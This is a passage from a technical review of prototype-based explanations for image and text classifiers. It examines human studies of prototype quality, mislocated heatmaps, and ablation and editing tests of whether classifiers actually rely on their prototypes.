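For the first question, a worker saw two prototypes from different methods and could accept one, both or neither. The worker had to imagine someone pointing to the marked part and saying, for example, "This is a bird because of this part." For the second question, each of the prototypes that mattered most to the decision appeared beside the region it had matched in a new photograph, and workers accepted the pairs in which the two regions showed something similar.

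| Method | Prototypes accepted (%) | Matches accepted as similar (%) | Decisions guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. ProtoTree came second on prototypes but only fifth on matches. A method's prototype score therefore gives little idea of its match score. To accept a prototype, workers needed only one picture in which the marked region lay on a sensible part of the animal. A prototype that marks a wing in its own source photograph passes this test whatever it matches in other photographs. A paper that prints only the source pictures of its prototypes also fails to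 show what they match elsewhere.

No method reached 50 percent overall, but the exact figure of 43 percent is uncertain. Workers were told to look for pairs that were closer "than the other pair", so some may have rejected a decent match because the other was better. TesNet's rate ranged from 31 to 53 percent depending on which method supplied the other pair, although chance probably explains some of that range. The study also has no baseline of randomly paired regions.

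Davoodi and colleagues explain the mismatches by noting that a classifier gets the answer right as long as the photograph is closer to a prototype of the correct class than to those of the other classes, even if it barely resembles that prototype. Their clearest example was a TesNet with a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It was about 88 percent accurate, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

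High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier's prototype pictures explain its predictions. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with pieces of car photographs and briefly retrained it. Its accuracy was still 85.7 percent, compared with 87.2 percent with bird prototypes.

### Guessing the decision from the numbers

The last column of the table shows that people correctly guessed 96 percent of ProtoPNet's decisions, but this may not be evidence that the prototype images explained those decisions, because the workers saw more than the images. They also saw each of the ten prototypes' class number and confidence value, which was its similarity score as a percentage of the highest score. The instructions told them to look at the class numbers and said that the choice depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

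For ProtoPNet, this is almost enough to work out the answer. A class's score is a weighted sum of similarities, mostly to its own prototypes. If their weights are about equal to some value *w*, the score of class *c* from the displayed prototypes is

$$w\sum_{j\in T_c}s_j \;=\; w\,s_{\max}\sum_{j\in T_c}\frac{s_j}{s_{\max}},$$

where *T*<sub>c</sub> contains those of the ten that belong to class *c*. The fractions on the right are the confidence values on the screen. With invented numbers, a worker might see this:

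| Class number | Confidence values (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100, 94, 90, 71, 66, 60 | 481 |
| 42 | 83, 58 | 141 |
| 103 | 62, 55 | 117 |

Anyone can answer "17" without seeing the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes reproduced the network's decision, which removed most of the cases where answering without the pictures would fail. The real weights are not all equal, and the workers may well have studied the pictures, but the experiment had no group that saw only the numbers, so the 96 percent can't show that the pictures helped.

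ProtoPool's low score fits this reading. Its prototypes can belong to several classes, so each came with three class numbers, and counting these numbers often doesn't clearly favor one class. People accepted ProtoPool's matches only nine percentage points less often than ProtoPNet's, but they correctly guessed its decisions about half as often.

In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a bird photograph with ProtoPNet's explanations for four possible species, but without species names or similarity scores. They picked the correct species 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. ProtoPNet had classified all the photographs correctly, so the correct species was also its decision. The pictures clearly carry some information, but much less than the earlier 96 percent would suggest, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

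When Davoodi and colleagues kept only ProtoPool's ten strongest prototypes, just 12 percent of its decisions on the bird photographs stayed the same. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, 39 percent did. An explanation that shows ten prototypes would therefore leave out most of what determines a typical decision, even if all ten were clear. Anyone who explains decisions with a short list of prototypes can repeat this check in a few minutes, because it needs no human participants.

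### PIP-Net's reply

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues argue that a prototype can match dissimilar things because of the class labels. In their example, two children in a cartoon scene are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But a model that learns only from the labels "happy" and "sad", and pulls images of one class towards the same prototypes, may learn a single prototype that matches both the sun and the dog.

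PIP-Net therefore begins with self-supervised training. For each image patch, the network outputs a list of probabilities, one per prototype. Two altered views of the same patch produce two lists, *z*′ and *z*″, and the loss is −log(*z*′ · *z*″). If the network assigns 90 percent to one prototype and 10 percent to another in both views, the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If those two probabilities are swapped in one view, the dot product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. The loss reaches zero only when the network assigns 100 percent to the same prototype in both views. A second term prevents collapse by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch. Unlike SwAV's rule, it doesn't require equal use, because some things, like sky, are more common than others. Training then adds the species labels and keeps both terms.

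Nauta and colleagues took the ten bird photographs that best matched each prototype and recorded how often the matching patch contained the same annotated body part.

| Model | Encoder | Part purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, self-supervised stage only | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ResNet | 0.65 |
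| PIP-Net, self-supervised stage only | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

The finished model does much better than the earlier ones, but the evidence for the self-supervised stage is mixed. With the ConvNeXt encoder, its prototypes were purer than ProtoPNet's even before training on species labels. But ProtoPNet had a ResNet encoder, and with the same kind of encoder the self-supervised prototypes were less pure. Purity rose by more than 0.3 with both encoders once training included species labels, which counts somewhat against the idea that labels are the main cause of the problem. Some of that rise may be due to selection, because the final average covers only the prototypes that the classifier uses.

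Both encoders were also pretrained before PIP-Net's own first stage, so the figures don't come from a network that learned everything from its prototype loss.

The purity score on birds covers only the ten best matches, which should be good. A tougher test used 158 ImageNet categories with labelled parts and included every patch where a prototype was clearly present. Purity was 92 percent, although a patch counted as correct if it overlapped the part at all. PIP-Net classified 85 percent of these images correctly, compared with 91 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt. PIP-Net makes good matches more common, but the paper has no study with people, so it is still unclear whether they would accept those matches as similar.

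### Misplaced regions

A match can also look right or wrong because the program marked the wrong place. Davoodi and colleagues show a prototype that was active on the background but seemed to concern the object because its rectangle also covered part of the foreground. In their own study, they replaced the rectangles with outlines of the active area, so oversized rectangles did not cause the low similarity scores they found.

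An outline can still be in the wrong place, because enlarging the encoder's coarse similarity map assumes that each cell of the grid depends on the part of the photograph directly beneath it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested this by blacking out the pixels that a map ranks highest, up to 2 percent of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity score remained. The better the map, the less of the score should remain. With ProtoTree's own maps for its bird prototypes, 98 percent remained on average, compared with 99 percent when the pixels were chosen at random. With prototypical relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network's layers to the pixels, 78 percent remained.

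ProtoTree's own maps placed 35.4 percent of its prototypes and 51.9 percent of its matches in test photographs almost entirely on the background. The better maps, made with relevance propagation, put both figures at 0.5 percent. Someone who trusted the standard maps would therefore greatly overestimate how much ProtoTree relies on a bird's surroundings to recognise it. The 0.5 percent figure isn't exact either. Another way of tracing the score back put 8.7 percent of the prototypes and 14.5 percent of the matches on the background, though it did worse on the deletion test.

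ProtoPNet's maps were much less misleading. With a ResNet-50 encoder, its own maps placed 2.1 percent of prototypes on the background, and relevance propagation placed 1.4 percent there. Its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a misplaced region would usually fall on some part of the bird.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. The receptive field of a grid vector is the set of pixels that can affect it. In most earlier part-prototype models, it covers the whole image on average, and the lowest figure is about 70 percent. The score for a small box drawn around a beak may therefore depend on every pixel in the photograph.

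A pixel that can affect the score may not affect it noticeably. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that, for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, blacking out less than 2 percent of the image was enough, on average, to remove four fifths of a prototype's similarity score. So a small area can be necessary for a match. Testing whether it is also sufficient requires keeping that area unchanged and altering the rest of the image.

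*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) did this for four models. For each test photograph, the researchers took the highest-scoring prototype, drew its box, and computed noise designed to lower the score by changing only pixels outside the box. If the box contained everything that affected the score, the score would not change.

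| Model | Fall in the prototype's score (%) | Shift of the box (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall in score with the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 1.7 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 8.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 1.7 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 0.1 |

The shift is 100 percent minus the overlap of the old and new boxes. These results are close to worst cases, because the noise was designed to do damage, and ordinary background changes would presumably matter less. The failures can also occur separately. TesNet's score depends very little on anything outside the box, but people still found most of its matches unlike the prototype.

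The remedy in the last column draws on two kinds of training. In one, the network processes each photograph a second time with everything outside the box masked, and the loss penalises any change in the similarity map. In the other, the program covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Sacha and colleagues report the best combination for each model, which for TesNet was the random rectangles alone. ProtoPool improved the least. None of the four models lost accuracy on unaltered photographs, though masking made training about 40 percent slower.

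### Restricting what a patch can depend on

Carmichael and colleagues address the problem by changing the architecture. In their model, PixPNet, they cut the encoder off at an earlier layer, where each vector depends on a limited part of the image. They calculate exactly which part, and the program marks it instead of enlarging a map. This guarantees that pixels outside the marked region don't affect the score, whereas the other remedies only reduce the problem.

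They tested the marking by starting from an image of random pixels and restoring the true pixels in the order given by the map. For a version in which each vector covers 9.7 percent of the image, the prototype regained its full score after 13 percent of the pixels were restored. With the usual enlarged map, it took 84 percent.

The version with this guarantee, whose receptive field covers 9.7 percent of the image, classified 75.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 79.8 percent for a version with a receptive field of 52.5 percent and 81.8 percent for one that covers the whole image. The versions use different encoders, so the receptive field may not explain the entire difference. The 9.7 percent version had higher consistency than the whole-image version (66.9 against 56.4 percent) but lower stability under noise (45.0 against 64.7 percent).

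A precisely marked region can still be meaningless to people. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that their changes don't remove the gap between human and network similarity, and that only studies with people can show whether the explanations are useful.

### Plausible pictures and wrong predictions

If explanations were good evidence, people should believe them less when the network is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this with about 50 crowd workers per study. Each worker saw one prediction at a time, with its explanation but without the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which explain predictions with heatmaps instead of prototypes.

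| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct species chosen from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People believed more than half of each method's wrong predictions. The gap between the first two columns is 20 points for ProtoPNet, so its explanations did help people somewhat to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The gap is only three points for ProtoTree, so people believed its wrong predictions almost as readily as its correct ones.

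Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what seems to support a claim already made. The study can't separate this from a general habit of answering "correct", because no group judged predictions without an explanation. The researchers left out such a group because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging. But that would have made their answers a useful measure of how often people say "correct" out of habit.

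The participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were negative but not significantly different from zero. Davoodi and colleagues criticise this part of the study because people interpret rating scales differently and because the pictures used the misleading rectangles. Their own study avoided both problems and still found that most matches looked unlike the prototype.

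People seem to like these explanations despite these problems. Participants rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores. They would give up the explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, and they wanted the larger gain for high-risk uses. People may therefore like an explanation and feel that they understand it even when it has misled them.

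The GradCAM row suggests a partial remedy. Its explanations hardly helped when people saw one at a time, but when people saw four rival explanations side by side, they chose the right one 71 percent of the time for photographs that the network had classified correctly. A report could similarly show a prototype's best match beside the best matches of two or three other prototypes, without saying which is which. If readers can't tell them apart, the prototype's match is weak evidence, however convincing it looked alone.

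### Which failures carry over to networks without labels

Patch prototypes in vision transformers such as DINOv2 can also highlight the wrong region, because these networks pass information between patches at every layer. The "Elsewhere" directions that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 are an example. The pixels that affected these directions were on the animal, outside the warm area of the heatmap. A smaller box is unlikely to fix this. The test by Sacha and colleagues needs labels only for its accuracy figures, and it would work unchanged on a DINOv2 prototype.

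Prototypes are probably sensitive to compression and cameras too. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, report that similarity in the representation spaces of large visual encoders depends partly on JPEG compression and camera model, as well as image content. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) uses the same set of measurements, which includes sharpening, resizing, exposure and 88 camera models. These findings concern distances between images and don't show that any prototype represents a camera.

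Self-supervised networks can also learn to rely on traces of the camera and image compression. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the network learned to use compression because it predicted the label. Self-supervised training has no labels, but both views of an image come from the same file, so they share a camera and a compression setting that most other images in the batch don't have. A network can make the two views agree by detecting either. Resizing and blurring the crops will weaken the traces, but these studies didn't measure how much survives in the prototypes of SwAV or DINO.

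The computed noise was also not tested on label-free prototypes in this work. Finding it requires only the similarity scores and their gradients, and SwAV and DINO provide both, so there is little reason to expect them to resist it.

The problem of prototypes matching regions that look unlike them applies partly to self-supervised networks. These networks train without class labels, which removes the cause that Nauta and colleagues describe, a label that ties a sun to a dog. But an image that resembles none of the prototypes is still assigned to a cluster. ACE, which forms clusters by grouping vectors without labels, had the lowest share of similar pairs in the study by Davoodi and colleagues, although its vectors came from a classifier. In contrast, Laina and colleagues found high coherence scores for most of SeLa's clusters. Those scores concern whole images, and no one in these studies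 asked people to compare the patch prototypes of DINOv2 or DINOv3 with the regions they match.

The figures on wrong predictions have no direct counterpart here, since a network trained without labels doesn't predict a species. But people can wrongly believe the name that someone has given to a prototype. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but worst at locating the areas where those features were active. To test names as Kim and colleagues tested predictions, researchers could show people galleries with both correct and deliberately wrong names, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

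## Testing whether a network uses its prototypes

When researchers report how well a SwAV or DINO network classifies images, the classifier normally doesn't use the prototypes. Both methods place a projection head, a few extra layers, between the encoder and the prototypes. SwAV's encoder produces 2,048 numbers for an image, the head reduces them to 128, and the prototypes are vectors in this smaller space. In the SwAV paper, Caron and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier on the 2,048 numbers, so it used neither the head nor the prototypes. DINO's head reduces the encoder's output to 256 numbers before comparing them with the prototypes, and in the DINO paper Caron and colleagues state that later tasks use the encoder's output.

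A prototype may match zebras perfectly without a later classifier using it to recognise them. The head calculates the prototype's score from the encoder's output, so that output must contain the information the prototype responds to. But the classifier learns its own mapping from that output to labels, which may or may not rely on the same information.

"The network uses its prototypes" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

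| Claim | Test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The prototypes shaped the encoder during training | Retrain with different prototypes | The new encoder arranges images in the same way |
| The prototypes describe the finished representation space | Change the concept in an image and see whether the prototype's score changes | The score ignores the concept |
| The prototypes take part in a decision | Remove or replace a prototype's signal | The decision stays the same |

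### Retraining with different prototypes

SwAV lost only 0.8 points of accuracy when it trained with fixed random prototypes. Accuracy also fell only slightly, from 73.9 to 72.8 percent, when Caron and colleagues used 300 prototypes instead of the usual 3,000. SwAV spreads images equally across its prototypes, so each of the 300 gets about 4,300 ImageNet images, more than three categories' worth. Hardly any of them could match a single category, yet a classifier on the encoder's output could still tell the 1,000 categories apart almost as well as with 3,000 prototypes. The encoder can evidently learn to separate zebras from other animals without a prototype that holds only zebras.

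SwAV still needs prototypes to train, since its loss compares prototype assignments. Parts of a network that a later classifier never uses can also improve the encoder. In a short DINO training run, Caron and colleagues raised accuracy from 62.2 to 69.3 percent by giving the projection head four layers instead of two, although the accuracy test doesn't use the head.

Accuracy is a crude measure of how the prototypes affected the encoder, because two equally accurate encoders can arrange images differently. Running k-means on both encoders' vectors for the same images would show more of how their groupings differ. Testing a single prototype this way is harder. If a researcher deletes the zebra prototype and retrains, another prototype may take its place. The zebra cluster might also have disappeared with a new random seed, so the comparison needs several runs that keep the prototype and use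 different seeds.

### Changing the concept in the image

An edited photograph can show what a prototype responds to, because the researcher knows exactly what changed. For the zebra prototype, the obvious edits are adding stripes to a horse and removing them from a zebra. The table gives the change in similarity score expected under each interpretation of the prototype.

| Edit | Tracks zebras by their shape | Tracks stripes | Tracks striped, horse-shaped animals | Tracks grassland |
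|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add stripes to a horse | no change | rises | rises | no change |
| Remove stripes from a zebra | no change | falls | falls | no change |
| Add stripes to a sofa | no change | rises | no change | no change |
| Move a zebra from grassland to a car park | no change | no change | no change | falls |

The first two edits can't show whether the network is responding to stripes in general or only to striped, horse-shaped animals, or whether it is responding to the zebra's shape or to the grassland. The striped sofa tests the first distinction, and the zebra in the car park tests the second. Each edit also needs an equally crude control, such as repainting the zebra's existing stripes.

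To test whether a classifier relies on the prototype, the researcher has to record the classifier's label as well as the prototype's score. If painted stripes raise the score but the label is still "horse", the prototype detects stripes but the classifier doesn't depend on it, at least for that photograph. If both the score and the label change, the classifier may or may not rely on the prototype, because the stripes also alter many other things in the encoder's output, and one of those may have changed the label.

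### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A linear probe that reads "zebra" from the encoder's output shows that the information is there, but not that anything else reads it. A little algebra makes the difference clear. Let *h* be the encoder's output and *u* a direction of length one that tracks the zebra prototype's score. Removing that direction gives

$$h' = h-(h\cdot u)\,u.$$

If a classifier's score for "zebra" is *w* · *h* + *b*, the removal changes it by

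$$w\cdot h'-w\cdot h=-(h\cdot u)(w\cdot u).$$

The factor *h* · *u* is the signal a probe can read, and *w* · *u* measures how much the classifier relies on that signal. A probe can be perfectly accurate even when *w* · *u* is zero and the classifier doesn't use the signal at all.

Suppose two of the numbers in the encoder's output are both 1 for zebras and 0 for everything else, and the classifier uses only the second. A probe on the first number will identify zebras correctly every time, but removing that number won't change any of the classifier's decisions. A researcher can tell this from the weights if the classifier is linear, but has to remove the number and check the decisions if it has several layers.

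SwAV and DINO are harder to test because a nonlinear projection head sits between the encoder's output and the prototypes, so the prototypes are not directions in that output. One solution is to fit a linear predictor of the prototype's score from the encoder's output and remove the corresponding direction. Researchers should also report how well the predictor does on new images, because if it accounts for only half of the variation in the score, removing the direction leaves much of the prototype's signal in place.

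### What removal can break, and what it can miss

Removing one concept often damages others that overlap with it. Suppose the zebra direction *u* and a horse direction *v* have a cosine of 0.6. An image vector equal to *v* originally scores 1 on the horse direction. After the removal of *u*, it scores

$$v\cdot\big(v-(v\cdot u)u\big)=1-0.6^2=0.64.$$

The horse signal has unintentionally lost more than a third of its strength. Some overlap is unavoidable in the prototypes' own space because SwAV has 3,000 prototypes in 128 dimensions, where at most 128 directions can be perpendicular to one another.

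A fall in zebra recognition after removing a prototype is convincing only when compared with the results for horses, tigers and unrelated objects. Removing a random direction is too easy a control. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/2,048 of a vector's squared length, so removing it will do almost nothing. A fairer control is to remove another prototype's direction along which the images vary about as much. In the study of brain responses, removing 20 face prototypes was suitably selective, since the faces were lost but most of the rest of each picture survived.

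Removal can also miss a signal that the classifier uses. If the classifier outputs "zebra" whenever either of two signals is present, removing either one alone changes nothing. Only removing both reveals the dependence. Near-copies of a prototype create this situation, so they have to be removed together.

Setting a signal to zero may also produce a vector unlike anything the classifier met in training. Setting it to its average *m* over many images is safer:

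$$h' = h-(h\cdot u-m)\,u.$$

The classifier should stay fixed throughout. Retraining it after the removal tests whether the information remains elsewhere in the encoder's output, rather than how the classifier made its original decision.

### Replacing one signal with another

Replacement makes a more specific prediction than removal. The researcher takes a photograph of a horse and exchanges the strengths of its zebra and horse signals. If *u* and *v* are perpendicular, the exchange is

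$$h' = h+(h\cdot v-h\cdot u)(u-v).$$

If the classifier relies on these two signals, its answer should change from "horse" to "zebra". General damage to the vector might also change the answer, but rarely to "zebra".

The same idea can show whether the painted stripes affected the classifier through the prototype. The researcher paints stripes on the horse but holds the prototype's signal at its value for the unpainted horse. If the classifier outputs "horse" again, the stripes had affected it through that signal. If it still outputs "zebra", they affected it some other way.

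Replacing the bird classifier's prototypes with ones cut from car photographs is a less strict test, because brief retraining let the classifier adapt to them. Its accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the original classifier worked without using its own prototypes.

### Explanations that name the wrong prototype

Even when a classifier decides through prototypes, its explanation can identify the wrong one. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports two such errors in text classifiers. These classifiers turn a passage into a vector, measure its similarity to each learned prototype, and in most designs multiply the similarities by weights to get a score for each class.

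Two of the three systems examined, ProtoTex and Proto-lm, wrongly named the prototypes closest to the input passage as the most influential, ignoring the weights. The systems also erred by illustrating each prototype with the training passage whose vector was nearest, because the classifier never uses that vector in its calculation. In ProtoTex and Proto-lm, every prototype was some distance from the passage used to illustrate it.

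Their fix, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by similarity multiplied by the weight for the predicted class. It also requires all weights to be positive, because negative weights let a class win mainly through evidence against its rivals. After training, it replaces each prototype with the vector of its nearest training passage, much as ProtoPNet does with image patches. The displayed passage is then the one the classifier compares with new text.

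The new ranking improves on distance alone, but it can still name the wrong prototype. With invented numbers, three prototypes might contribute like this to a choice between "positive review" and "negative review":

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Weight for "negative" | Contribution to "positive" | Contribution to its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
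| B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Ranking by distance alone puts prototype A first, and the corrected ranking puts B first. But B contributes almost equally to both classes, while C accounts for 0.70 of the 0.85 by which "positive" leads. Ranking prototypes by how much they contribute to the lead over the strongest rival class would identify C, as would removing each prototype in turn. Even then, a short list of prototypes can leave out most of the reasons for a decision, as it did with ProtoPool.

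Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as minor. That is fair for Proto-lm and a third system, ProtoPatient, which on average gained 0.7 and 0.6 points respectively. ProtoTex lost 2.9 points on average, and some of its losses were severe. Its accuracy with the language model BERT fell from 66.7 to 53.0 percent, close to guessing, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Moving a prototype onto a real example changes what the classifier computes, so papers should report accuracy measured after the move.

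### Systems that decide through prototypes

Several recent systems for images and other signals also compute their decisions from prototypes. Zhu and colleagues (2025) used part prototypes clustered from DINOv2's patch vectors. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes for heart recordings and sounds, and *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses them for parts of images. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) has a similar aim but deliberately avoids prototypes.

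| System | How it learns its prototypes or features | How they reach the decision | Evidence of meaning | Claims it supports, apart from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Clusters the patches of each class, using class labels | Weighted best matches for each class | Matches fall on the same bird part | Membership, but only purity |
| ProtoSSL | Contrastive training without labels, which come in later | Logistic regression on prototype scores | Medical students judged examples and matches | Similarity, in one direction |
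| DINO-QPM | Trains features on class labels | Adds up five features for each class | Activity falls on the bird | None |
| DisParQ | Rebuilds DINOv2's image vector, without labels | A decoder, then a classifier | People found concepts in new images; part labels | Coherence; membership, but only purity |

All four satisfy half of the use claim, because the output must depend on the prototypes or features. The other half is that the output depends on them because they detect the named concept. An explanation that shows which prototypes contributed doesn't establish this. Edited images like the striped horse would be the natural test.

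In the system by Zhu and colleagues, each prototype contributes only to its own class. The program finds the patch most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarity by a learned weight, and adds up the results for each class to get its score. A prototype therefore contributes the same amount to its class's lead over another class as it does to its class's score, which avoids the problem with prototype B.

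However, the prototypes are averages of patch vectors, and Song and colleagues point out that the method doesn't move them onto real examples. As in the text classifiers, the patch displayed for a prototype is only the nearest neighbour of the vector used in the calculation. The second stage of training keeps the prototypes fixed while it adjusts new layers in the encoder, so the nearest patch may change, and any gallery made before that stage needs redoing.

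### ProtoSSL

ProtoSSL separates learning prototypes from labelling them. For heart recordings, Song and colleagues trained an encoder and 1,000 prototypes together on unlabelled data. The contrastive loss compared the patterns of prototype scores from two recordings of the same patient, so the network had to encode what it learned in its prototype scores. A penalty for crowding kept the prototypes apart.

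Labels come in when someone wants to diagnose a condition. For each prototype and diagnosis, the program calculates

$$q=\frac{\text{mean score with the diagnosis}-\text{mean score without it}}{\text{typical spread of the scores}},$$

and then assigns 14 different prototypes to every diagnosis so that the total of *q* is as high as possible. It replaces each assigned prototype with the most similar piece of a training recording that has that diagnosis. Finally, a logistic regression learns to predict the diagnoses from the scores.

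A prototype can be assigned a label without matching it. The PTB-XL dataset has 71 labels, and each is assigned 14 prototypes, so 994 of the 1,000 prototypes get a label, including any that fit none of the labels well. Better evidence of a match is that separate assignments on three datasets paired the same prototypes with the same diagnosis far more often than expected by chance.

Seven final-year medical students compared ProtoSSL with a model that learned its prototypes from the PTB-XL labels. They accepted 91.4 percent of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4 percent for the other model. They found 82.9 percent of ProtoSSL's matches with new recordings convincing, compared with 67.9 percent for the other model. The *p*-value for both differences was 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so all seven must have rated ProtoSSL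 higher on both questions. The other model was slightly better at diagnosis.

The comparison is fair, but the 91.4 percent is weaker evidence about the original prototypes than it seems. The program shows only recordings that already have the diagnosis, so any prototype has a good chance of looking right. The figure for matches is more relevant to the similarity claim, since it shows that people often agree when the network treats two recordings as alike. The study covered only cases that both models got right, so it can't show whether the explanations would make a wrong diagnosis look convincing.

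Song and colleagues also report that, for each diagnosis, the regression gives the prototypes assigned to it more weight than all others. This supports the view that the assignments describe how the regression decides, though a prototype's contribution in a particular case is its weight multiplied by its score.

Random prototypes are a useful control, as a further comparison shows. Prototypes made by clustering vectors from another pretrained encoder for heart recordings worked no better than random vectors in the same space.

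### DINO-QPM

DINO-QPM keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a small network on its patch vectors to produce features. An optimisation step then selects 50 features and gives five to each class. A class's score is the sum of its five features, each averaged over the image. Zimmermann and colleagues chose this design partly because nothing makes similarity to a prototype agree with human judgment. Because the small network learns its features from class labels, they aren't evidence about what DINOv2 learned without labels.

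The decision between Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird is easy to follow because the two species share four of their five features. Only the fifth can separate them, and for Brewer's blackbird it is active on the beak. On the bird photographs, DINO-QPM was 88.3 percent accurate, compared with 87.9 percent for a linear classifier on DINOv2's whole-image vector.

The main evidence that the features make sense is a measure called plausibility, the share of their activity that falls within a slightly enlarged outline of the bird. Plausibility was 95.0 percent, but it reached 99.2 percent in a variant that classified from the whole-image vector, even though that variant's maps had no direct connection to the decision. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat the higher figure as less meaningful. A map can lie almost entirely on the bird without showing what the classifier used. Plausibility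 also doesn't test whether a feature matches any particular concept, since a feature could respond to different parts of the bird in different images and still score 100 percent.

### DisParQ

DisParQ is the only one of the four that uses no labels, either to learn its prototypes or to choose the examples it shows for them. It has 1,024 prototypes, selects at most 16 for an image, and assigns each position in the image to exactly one of these. For each selected prototype, it also stores an attribute, a short code for how this instance differs from the prototype. A decoder learns to rebuild DINOv2's whole-image vector from only the selected prototypes' identities, positions and attributes. On ImageNet, Pardyl and colleagues measured 83.2 percent accuracy for a classifier using the rebuilt vector, compared with 83.4 percent using DINOv2's own vector.

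In one study, 120 people saw a prototype's top examples and chose which of four regions in a new image matched it, or none of them. They were right 69 percent of the time with DisParQ and 60 percent with PIP-Net. This is direct evidence that patch prototypes learned from DINOv2's vectors are coherent, but not that DINOv2's own prototypes are. The researchers used only 21 prototypes from each method, drawn from those that mattered most to a prediction, so another selection could change the gap noticeably.

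A test with labelled object parts shows high purity but much lower coverage. Given one region, such as an animal's head, the program ranked regions of other images by how similar their prototypes were to that region's. The top result showed the same part 79.7 percent of the time. But the full ranking scored 30.5 on a scale where 100 means that every region with the same part comes before all others. A control given each region's group of parts, but not the specific part, scored 44.7. Many regions that people label the same way evidently have different prototypes.

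Pardyl and colleagues also deleted one prototype at a time from an image's description, decoded the rest again, and measured how far the predicted class's score dropped. Across 25 examples, the four largest drops made up 56 to 100 percent of the sum of all drops, and the largest alone made up 17 to 52 percent. For one blue jay, the head and a wing together accounted for 81 percent.

These percentages give each fall's share of the total, not its size. Four tiny falls would also add up to 100 percent if no other deletion lowered the score. The total also leaves out prototypes whose removal raises the score, and deleting prototypes one at a time can miss two that can substitute for each other. To show that the prototypes decided the answer, researchers would have to report how often deleting them changed the predicted class, and how often deleting four others did.

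The attributes make the result harder to interpret. A linear classifier lost 12.2 points of accuracy without them, which suggests that much of the information separating similar classes is in the attributes rather than in the prototypes' identities. Within the prototype for four-legged animals' heads, for example, the attributes separate leopards, tigers and domestic cats. Deleting the head prototype from a photograph of a leopard presumably also deletes the information that the head is a leopard's, so the fall in the score can't show which of the two mattered. Keeping the head prototype but giving it the attribute from a tiger's head would separate the two effects.
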